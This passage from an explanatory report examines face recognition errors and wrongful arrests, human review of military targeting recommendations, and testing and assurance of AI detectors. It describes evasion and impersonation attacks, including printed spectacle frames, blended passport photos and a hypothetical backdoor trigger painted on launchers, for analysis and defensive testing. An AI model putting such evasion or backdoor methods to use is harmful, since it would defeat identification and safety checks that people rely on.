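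Large tests also show low error rates. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor, reports that it came first in NIST's latest search of 12 million police photographs, and that its algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. Children remain difficult to recognize. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when a photograph from their early teens was ten years old.

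False match rates vary much more between groups than miss rates do. With one algorithm, NIST measured a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, all at the same threshold. If each were compared with 1,000 people from their own group, a Nigerian woman over 65 would have about 14 false matches on average, and a Polish man aged 20 to 35 would have about 0.06. These are extreme examples from one product, but the photos were good, front-facing portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that such gaps can arise when the training data contain too few faces from a group.

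The gaps between groups are not inevitable. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) summarises the agency's early findings that searches of American police photographs produced more false positives for Black women, but that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that governments should use only the best algorithms, whose differences between groups NIST had called "undetectable". This is good advice for a buyer, but an agency has to know which algorithm it has, because in December 2025 NIST still found that leading algorithms generally, though not always, distribute errors unevenly. AI CERTs reports second-hand figures from another laboratory that put false positives at 0.04% for white subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

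The photographs in NIST's demographic tests are also better than most pictures from a street. The agency compares visa-style portraits with pictures taken at border crossings, whereas a street camera often looks down on people and catches a face from the side, in a few dozen pixels. Grother shows that even a tiny image, 32 by 24 pixels, can get a high score against a stranger. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. If a blurred picture raised the false match rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, a search of 12 million people would produce 1,200 false matches instead of 12. Recognizing faces is probably harder still on a battlefield, because of dust, helmets and wounds, and Grother lists injury among the remaining causes of error.

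### Fifteen known arrests

*More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* (Yu and Wessler) lists 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after a false face recognition match. Most of the known cases involve Black people. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case brings the total to at least 15. Police in Kentucky arrested him over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Other counts are lower. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives at least nine as of March 2026.

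All these counts are minimums, because a suspect may never learn that the police searched for his face. They also don't give an error rate, which would require the number of searches and correct arrests.

In each case a human could have stopped the error. At least seven of the arrests followed a line-up in which a witness picked the person whom the software had found. Such a pick often adds little independent evidence, because when a face search selects an innocent person from millions, that person looks very like the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent suspect 5% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 16. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A detective who compares the two photographs has the same problem and is also prone to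 automation bias.

Police also ignored non-facial evidence that they had the wrong person. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect on the video was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and somebody on the list ran a face recognition search. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had produced her name, but told police in two others only that somebody had "recognized" her.

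The best-documented case is that of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman. He lived more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, where a man at a McDonald's had asked a young girl to leave with him. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, describes a new complaint that Dillon's lawyers asked the court to accept on 30 November. According to the lawyers, a police sergeant used his phone to photograph a screen playing the surveillance footage. An officer at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a search with one of these photos and emailed the result, "Similarity: 93%", as a match. Three days later, an analyst at the same office ran the photo through several other programs and found nothing, but nobody told the officer in charge of the case.

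The failed searches do not clear Dillon, since those galleries may not have contained his photograph. But a judge who hears only about the successful search will give it too much weight. If each of five programs had a 10% chance of producing a false match, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would.

Dillon told the investigating officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Grother notes that people can still be better than software at ruling somebody out, by finding a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. A detective sergeant in another city offered to help if he was sent a picture that was not a photograph of a screen, but he never received one. Police showed a line-up to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen the encounter. Licence-plate readers in the area had not recorded Dillon's truck or motorcycle around that date, and the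 investigating officer left this out of his warrant application. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that no reasonable magistrate who had all the facts would have found grounds for an arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months after the arrest. The city opposes the new complaint, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

### What courts and police departments have changed

In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the suit at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio says the department's policy already allowed officers to use face matches only as leads. According to a complaint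 quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a Reno officer testified that an arrest based on a face match needed corroboration and that he had none.

Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. This rule deals directly with the lookalike problem by requiring officers to find another kind of evidence. Detroit's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The fall will have prevented some false leads and probably some good ones, but nobody has measured how many of each. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition altogether.

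A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. This should keep out the worst products. It would not have helped Dillon much, because a detective can't tell from a good result on portraits how far to trust a match from a phone picture of a screen.

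### Face searches in war and at the border

Clearview AI, an American company with a gallery of billions of pictures copied from the web, gave Ukraine free access to its software soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Time magazine reported that by November 2023, more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials were using it and had identified over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Ukraine has also used the software at checkpoints and to identify dead soldiers. In a gallery of ten billion pictures, even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce an average of ten false matches per search, so a name from such a search needs to be checked against documents or other evidence.

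The New York Times reported in March 2024 that after the October 7, 2023 attack, Israel used face recognition in Gaza first to look for hostages and then to find people with ties to Hamas. Its sources said that the software had wrongly flagged some civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers at a checkpoint picked the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd, detained him, and released him two days later. People detained this way have no lawyer at hand and cannot find out which photograph they matched.

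In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government databases. That autumn Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that it treated a match as definitively determining a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. In January 2026 the site reported that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. If Thompson's account is right, ICE let a match override the evidence that might correct it, which reverses the principle the Kentucky judge later applied.

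### Glasses, masks and blended passport photographs

Grother separates two kinds of attack on face recognition. In evasion, someone tries to keep the software from matching him to his own stored picture. In impersonation, which engineers call spoofing, he tries to make the software match him to somebody else's. Faces are easier to copy than fingerprints because most people's pictures are on social media or a company website.

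The best-known experiment tested both. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames and wore them in front of face recognition networks whose parameters they knew. One of the researchers, a man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images. That network had learned to recognise only a handful of people, so it was much easier to fool than an unknown algorithm searching a gallery of millions. Ordinary disguises are becoming less effective. In another of Grother's tests, algorithms from about 2023 found him among 12 million people even though he wore sunglasses.

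A less conspicuous method is to blend photographs of two people and apply for a passport with the result. Both people may then be able to use the passport. Software that inspects only the blended picture performs poorly on blending methods it was not trained on. Detection is more reliable at the border, where an officer can compare the passport picture with a live photograph of the traveller.

### When the attacker is a protester

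Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that the word "attacker" obscures a political choice. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and the developers who harden it against evasion do not decide which of them a government will look for. They observe that DARPA never specified who would be doing the deceiving when it announced the GARD programme. The same reasoning applies to a refugee, who may have every right to avoid being recognised by the government he fled.

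Attacks on machine learning systems can serve the public. A photographer can slightly alter pictures of a demonstration before posting them, so that software has trouble identifying the people shown. Someone who suspects that a company trained its model on his photographs can use membership inference to check, and perhaps sue. A researcher can query a secret credit-scoring model to learn whether it takes account of race. A developer who blocks these attacks protects the system from outside scrutiny as well as from criminals.

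Albert and colleagues also describe an arms race between protesters and the state. When protesters cover their faces, the state buys software that recognises partly covered ones. When they wear patterned clothing, the state hardens its models with a publicly available toolkit. When they try printed glasses, the state stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk. Each defence leaves people with less privacy than they had before the arms race began. Albert and colleagues admit that this scenario may seem far-fetched, and it does depend on the state paying for every step.

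Six years later, their general worry looks better founded than their explanation of how the harm would come about. Algorithms now recognise faces in profile, in shadow and behind sunglasses, mostly because developers competed to make them more accurate. Developers did not need a special defence against protesters. Holding back research on adversarial attacks would therefore give protesters little protection. Some of that research also protects innocent people, since a system that resists impersonation is less likely to attribute someone else's crime to them.

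Albert and colleagues' proposals for vendors are more useful because they concern customers and uses. Companies would refuse to sell to governments with poor human rights records, decline to harden a system against protesters, and build in logs of how the customer uses it. The researchers concede that similar voluntary measures have had limited success against the misuse of spyware. A vendor that refuses may also lose the contract to a competitor.

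### Victims, the dead and soldiers at a gate

People who want face recognition to work well also have serious reasons. In February 2024 a man in Ohio was robbed and shot, and died in his apartment. A camera had recorded the attack, but the footage was too unclear for police to identify anyone, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). A face search contributed to the investigation of a suspect named Tolbert, and police who searched his home found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. Methods that let protesters defeat face recognition could also let killers do so, which gives a victim's family reason to want it to work.

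Identifying the dead is perhaps the most sympathetic use. A dead soldier's family may wait years for news, and a face search can suggest a name within minutes. Being recognised does not harm the dead person, but after a wrong match one family would hear that a living son was dead and another would still be searching. Injury makes errors more likely, so any name the search suggests should be checked against documents, dental records or DNA. Having the software for this humanitarian purpose does not stop an army from also using it to identify living soldiers and their relatives.

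Armies also want to protect their own people. Suppose a base keeps pictures of 500 known attackers, and 2,000 local workers and visitors pass through its gate each day. With the casino's software, the guards would get about one false alarm a day. Making the wrongly matched person wait while somebody checks his papers is a minor harm if it helps stop a bomber, but shooting him or detaining him for weeks is a serious one. A system that is harder to evade makes the gate safer however the guards respond, but their response determines how much a false match harms the person.

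Concealing a face search can hurt victims as well as suspects. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that police did not tell the judge about the face search when they applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home. The trial judge therefore excluded the evidence found there, including the alleged murder weapon, and prosecutors had to appeal the exclusion.

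## Human approval of machine recommendations

People approved every known wrongful arrest that followed a false face match, and people approved the strike on the school in Minab. Requiring a human to approve each recommendation therefore guarantees little by itself. The value of the approval depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer catches, which depends largely on whether the reviewer has information that the machine doesn't.

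### What a reviewer takes off the list

Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer checks each recommendation against evidence the program never used. She rejects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. A second reviewer sees only the data the program used, so a blurred picture that misled the program can mislead him too. He therefore rejects only a tenth of the wrong recommendations, and he also rejects 5% of the right ones.

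| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Errors among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Has separate evidence | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Sees only the machine's data | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 95 | 855 | 10% |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and r the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Then

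odds that an approved target is wrong = e/(1 − e) × (1 − c)/(1 − r)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The first reviewer reduces them to about 1 to 17, and the second only to 1 to 9.5. When c equals r, the review makes the list shorter but no more accurate. The random reviewer in the last row makes 50 rejections, nearly as many as the second reviewer's 55, so a commander can't tell from the number of rejections whether a review is working.

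Adding reviewers helps little unless they bring new information. Suppose a colleague checks the first reviewer's 905 approvals against yet another source, and again rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The error rate falls from 5.5% to 3.0%. If the colleague instead reads the same file as the first reviewer and catches only a tenth of the remaining errors, while still rejecting 5% of the right approvals, the error rate falls only to 5.2%.

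### Following a wrong machine and overruling a right one

Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Users who expected Maven to flag stale records before the Minab strike were at risk of errors of omission, which a rule about approving recommendations does nothing to prevent.

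The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. Both tendencies can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. The system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and the units using it habitually relied on its automatic settings.

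Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite mistake. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew were reporting that it was descending. The crew may therefore have misread a correct display rather than decided to distrust it.

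A reviewer who always trusts the machine, or always trusts himself, will sometimes trust the wrong one. Suppose a program classifies 90% of vehicles correctly as military or civilian, an analyst working separately gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 vehicles, they will disagree on about 340. The program is right about 270 of those and the analyst about 70. Always overruling the program would raise the number of errors from 100 to 300, while always deferring to it would leave all 100 of its errors uncorrected.

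The better policy is to treat a disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. Investigating all 340 cases could uncover up to 70 of the program's 100 mistakes. The other 30, where the analyst and the program were both wrong, would go unnoticed.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on how people use machine advice in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings, wingtips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds each to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

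After answering "friendly" or "enemy", participants usually received advice and could change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and had to keep their first answer. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

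Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

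The study doesn't report separate rates for right and wrong advice, so the curve shows which participants changed their answers on the algorithm's advice but not whether they were right to do so. The closest measure of good judgement covers participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time for those with the least AI background and almost 70% of the time for those with the most.

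The task was also harder than it sounds. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so it would be unfair to call this bias. Participants took some account of their own ability. Those who got no practice rounds right changed their answers after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

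### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to check the advice.

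| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It is the most useful figure for judging human review because it covers only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

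The 45% figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call them rates of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But the number of rounds in the calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with it. If the calculation includes those rounds, a cadet who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

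A rough calculation suggests that the cadets also made better use of correct advice. If the algorithm was right in half the rounds, as the random assignment implies, the public switched to the correct answer in about 10% of the rounds with correct advice and the cadets in about 11%. But the cadets had fewer mistakes to correct, because they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If the cadets' first answers in the test were about as accurate as in practice, they accepted around half of the corrections they needed. The public accepted between a fifth and a third, depending on how much they had improved since practice. The cadets' figure comes from only about 60 rounds, so it could easily be inaccurate.

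It isn't clear what made the cadets better. West Point teaches its students about AI and combat decisions, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, though they grant that they can't prove it. In their data, knowing more about AI didn't significantly reduce the chance of following wrong advice. But they tested only for a steady effect, and would have missed one that rose and then fell, as in the earlier survey. The cadets' training in general, their motivation, or the kind of student who gets into West Point could also explain the difference.

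Neither experiment is much like choosing targets in a war. The cadets were students, not serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit. Three visible features determined the answer in each easier case, and no lives depended on the answers. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became much more familiar with AI in between. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets attended an American academy.

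Two features of the design probably affected how often people followed bad advice. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, whereas an officer reviewing a target list sees the recommendation first. The algorithm was right only about half the time, although the participants didn't know that. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 good targets in a row may be less alert than a cadet in his third round.

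Better software can therefore weaken the human check. If a program's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but its reviewers relax and catch a tenth of the errors instead of half, they approve 54 wrong targets in every 1,000 recommendations instead of 50. If the error rate falls to 2%, the relaxed reviewers catch only 2 of the 20 errors, but they approve 18 wrong targets instead of 50, so the improvement is still well worth having.

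### The hours needed for a thousand targets

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. At that rate, one person could approve the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day in 5.6 hours. Spending an hour on each target would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift.

Suppose the 20-second review catches a tenth of the errors and the one-hour review catches half. If 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, the longer review takes an extra 994 hours and prevents 40 more wrong strikes, or about 25 hours of work for each. If only one target in 1,000 is wrong, preventing each additional wrong strike takes about 2,500 hours. An army with a very accurate program can therefore reasonably argue against spending an hour on every target, but it must first review a good sample of targets thoroughly to know that the program is that accurate.

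Planners can review much of a first-day target list before the war begins. If each target takes one analyst an hour, twenty analysts could review 1,000 targets in just over six working days. Somebody would still have to check the targets again shortly before the attack, because a building can change hands in the meantime, but the second check can focus on what has changed. Lack of time is a better excuse for a brief review when targets appear during the fighting.

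For targets such as warehouses, an army could fix the minimum review time and let the number of reviewers limit the number of strikes. Fifty people who each spend an hour per target can review 400 targets in an eight-hour day. Commanders would probably object that the enemy won't wait, and sometimes they would be right, for example when a launcher is about to fire. Such cases are a reason for a faster procedure when a target is urgent, but they don't justify reviewing every warehouse in 20 seconds.

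### The warning to Congress

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses for its hearing on the subject. Two came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which campaign on these issues, and the others came from research institutes and a university.

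A statement published by Amnesty International USA makes the stronger claim that mass killing can and often will follow when armies identify targets so quickly and routinely that "any human review risks becoming a rubber stamp". The arithmetic above supports the concern about rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who catches errors no better than chance adds nothing. Whether mass killing follows also depends on other factors, such as how many targets the program proposes and how many civilian deaths commanders are prepared to accept.

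The hearing is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how often reviews fail. The commission's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender, so the hearing isn't a fully independent source on that case.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July that two Democrats and a Republican in Congress had introduced a bill to ensure that humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* would require the defence secretary to establish procedures that identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping such a use of force. The procedures must also ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". On its own, that wording would allow a 20-second approval, so the strength of the oversight would depend largely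 on what the procedures required of the person approving.

### Designing a review that catches errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. An overseer who lacks either is responsible for harm without any real ability to prevent it. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it, so several of its recommendations rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

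The case is strongest for having people check a recommendation against independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. A targeting cell could do this by giving an analyst a building's coordinates without the program's label. The analyst would look at recent images, maps and public websites, record what the building appears to be, and only then see the recommendation. Participants in both aircraft experiments also answered before seeing the advice, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

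Giving the officer an explanation of the machine's reasoning is a poor substitute. The same review found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "changed phones three times this year" sounds like a reason to suspect somebody, but the score already takes it into account, so it gives the officer no new evidence.

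Reviewers also need time, though the experimental evidence for this is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine a shorter look with a more thoroughly hidden aircraft, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of time. Extra time is useful mainly when there is something to look up, since an officer who looks at the same blurred picture for an hour probably won't learn much more than he did in the first minute.

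Displaying a program's uncertainty can help an army decide which recommendations to check most carefully. Suppose the program marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Analysts spend an hour on each doubtful recommendation, catching half of the errors, and 20 seconds on each of the others, catching a tenth. They find 34 errors in 204 hours, compared with 50 errors in 1,000 hours if they spend an hour on every recommendation. But if the marking is no better than chance, they find only 18 errors in the same 204 hours. A program as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental one would be a very poor guide to which targets needed checking.

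Some evidence suggests that people respond to information about reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described it as still undergoing testing. In the matched public sample, the description made almost no difference. The description applied to the adviser in general, not to its confidence about a particular aircraft, and the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. Paying attention to the label would therefore improve the cadets' decisions only if the label were true.

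A reviewer who spots an error must also be free to refuse the recommendation. The first reviewer in the example doubted 95 recommendations, 50 of them wrong and 45 right. If her superiors want more targets and she feels able to act on only two-fifths of her doubts, she approves 80 wrong targets, and the error rate on her list rises from 5.5% to 8.3%. She spots errors as well as before, but she is under the kind of pressure that one of Abraham's sources described.

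Better training wouldn't solve the problem if an army's procedures tell its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with a biased operator. An army can protect reviewers who refuse to approve a target by letting any of them stop a strike until someone outside the chain of command has looked at the objection, and by not judging them on how many targets they approve. It can also treat any target that nobody has had time to review as rejected.

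Finally, an army can measure its reviewers' vigilance by deliberately inserting errors, such as mislabelled schools. Airport security services test screeners this way by projecting pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A targeting cell could mix 20 invented errors into each day's 1,000 recommendations, with a separate lock to prevent strikes on them. If the reviewers catch 10, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but reviewers with a true catch rate of only 10% would almost never find 10 out of 20. After a week at the same rate, the range narrows to between 42% and 58%.

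The test should include sound recommendations too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors. The invented errors must also be realistic, since a school wrongly recommended as a target is easier to notice in the middle of a town than beside a naval base.

Realistic invented errors also let the army estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers catch 10 of 20 invented errors and 50 real ones on the same day. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, there were about 100 real errors, and about 50 wrong targets are still on the approved list. If the invented errors were easier to spot than the real ones, the number of wrong targets still on the list is higher.

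## Testing and assurance before and after deployment

Inserting known errors shows how often reviewers catch a program's mistakes. An army also needs to know how often the program makes them, preferably before deploying it. A test can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for inputs like those tested. Showing that the rate is very low takes thousands of trials.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

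Suppose a detector examines n buses, chosen at random, and never labels one a launcher. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. As with the 21 photographs of the printed decal, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n it is close to

upper bound = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 buses without a mistake. If the detector does make mistakes, the test has to be longer.

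| Mistakes in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Good detectors often fail such a test. A detector that makes a mistake on 1 bus in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 buses. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 30,000. Bad detectors can also pass by luck. If a company builds 20 versions that each fail on 1 bus in 1,000, and tests each on a different 3,000 buses, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no mistakes, and a buyer who sees only that result will be misled.

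The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames don't count as 3,000 trials. At 30 frames a second, they cover 100 seconds and may show only a dozen vehicles. A test on buses doesn't measure how often the detector misses launchers. An army that can obtain only 60 enemy launchers for testing can't show that the miss rate is below about 5%, even if the detector finds all of them.

### Why the bound lapses

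The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the detector will process in use. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 buses stood in snow. Even with no failures on those 60, the failure rate in snow could be about 5%. If 80% of the buses in a northern winter are in snow, the overall rate could be 4%, which is 40 times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish. This is another example of distribution shift, and the choice of test data often makes it likely. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets.

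The bound also no longer holds after a software update, because the test was of the old version. Nor does it hold when an opponent chooses the inputs. If 1 vehicle in 100,000 happens to carry the orange triangle that triggers a backdoor, a random test of 3,000 vehicles has only a 3% chance of including one, but an enemy who knows about the triangle can paint it on all its launchers.

Testers therefore have to search for the worst inputs as well as sample ordinary ones. Finding a pattern that fools the detector proves it is vulnerable, but failing to find one shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had. The 3/n bound does not limit what a more skilled team could do. Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee, but only against very small changes to the input.

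### An assurance argument for one detector

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A short version of that evidence and argument for a hypothetical detector that searches drone video for missile launchers might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 buses as launchers and finds at least 85% of launchers. |
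| Conditions of use | Version 4 of the software, with one type of drone and camera, from 300 to 600 metres up, in daylight without snow, in two named provinces. An analyst checks every flag against another source. |
| Evidence | A team independent of the developer filmed 3,200 different buses, and the detector flagged none. It found 360 of 400 launchers. Testers who knew the software put printed patterns on 40 other buses, and the detector flagged two. |
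| Doubts | Only 60 of the launchers were the enemy's own models, and the detector found 51 of those. The team filmed the buses in peacetime. The testers had two weeks to design their patterns. |
| Approval ends | On 30 June. Earlier if the software or camera changes, snow falls, the enemy captures a drone, anyone finds a patterned vehicle, or the detector flags six or more buses in a week. |

The evidence supports the claim for ordinary buses, since 3/3,200 is just under 1 in 1,000, but not for patterned buses, where the true rate could be as high as 15%. The approval therefore has to end when somebody finds a patterned vehicle, and the analyst's check matters most before then.

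The claim about launchers is too strong. The classifier found 360 of 400, which supports a detection rate of at least 87%, but most of those launchers were dummies or belonged to the army itself. It found 51 of the 60 launchers that were enemy models, which supports a rate of only at least about 75%. An honest reviewer would make the developer lower the claim to 75% or film more enemy launchers. Writing out the argument makes this gap easy to see, while a brochure could hide it by advertising "90% detection".

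The limit of six buses a week also comes from a calculation. If the drones film 2,000 buses a week and the detector's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the highest the claim allows, it will flag two buses a week on average, and six or more in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the failure rate rises to 5 in 1,000, it will flag six or more in 93% of weeks. A limit of three would reveal a rise sooner but would ground a detector that still meets the claim about one week in three.

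Someone other than the developer should also judge the argument. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for outside assessors, arguing that they have fewer conflicts of interest and produce more credible findings. Early tests of the framework covered two real systems. The paper says one obstacle is a lack of incentives to undergo such a review. Armies could provide an incentive by refusing to buy systems that haven't had one.

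### Attacking a system before the enemy does

Testers need to know which attacks to try on a detector. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives them a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations. The 2025 edition added an index, which Vassilev said in a presentation lets people refer to individual attacks and defences. A contract could use the index to specify which attacks a detector must be tested against. NIST publishes the taxonomy in full and intends it to inform later standards, but it sets no pass mark and can't cover attacks that haven't been invented yet.

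DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test such attacks on military equipment. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a single 24-month phase of exercises in which a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, attacks ground and air vehicles that use AI. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wanted to learn how an enemy might combine several attacks. DARPA chose autonomous systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so the results could arrive early enough to change the systems.

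SABER is a research programme, and an army doesn't have to pass its exercises before using a detector. It also applies to only some of the AI that the Pentagon uses. It covers attacks on the computers that run a model, but DARPA told bidders that it excluded language models and focused on "discriminative" AI, which includes classifiers and detectors. The exercises could therefore reveal a good deal about a drone that looks for vehicles, but not about a language model that ranks targets in Maven.

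### The Pentagon's test office

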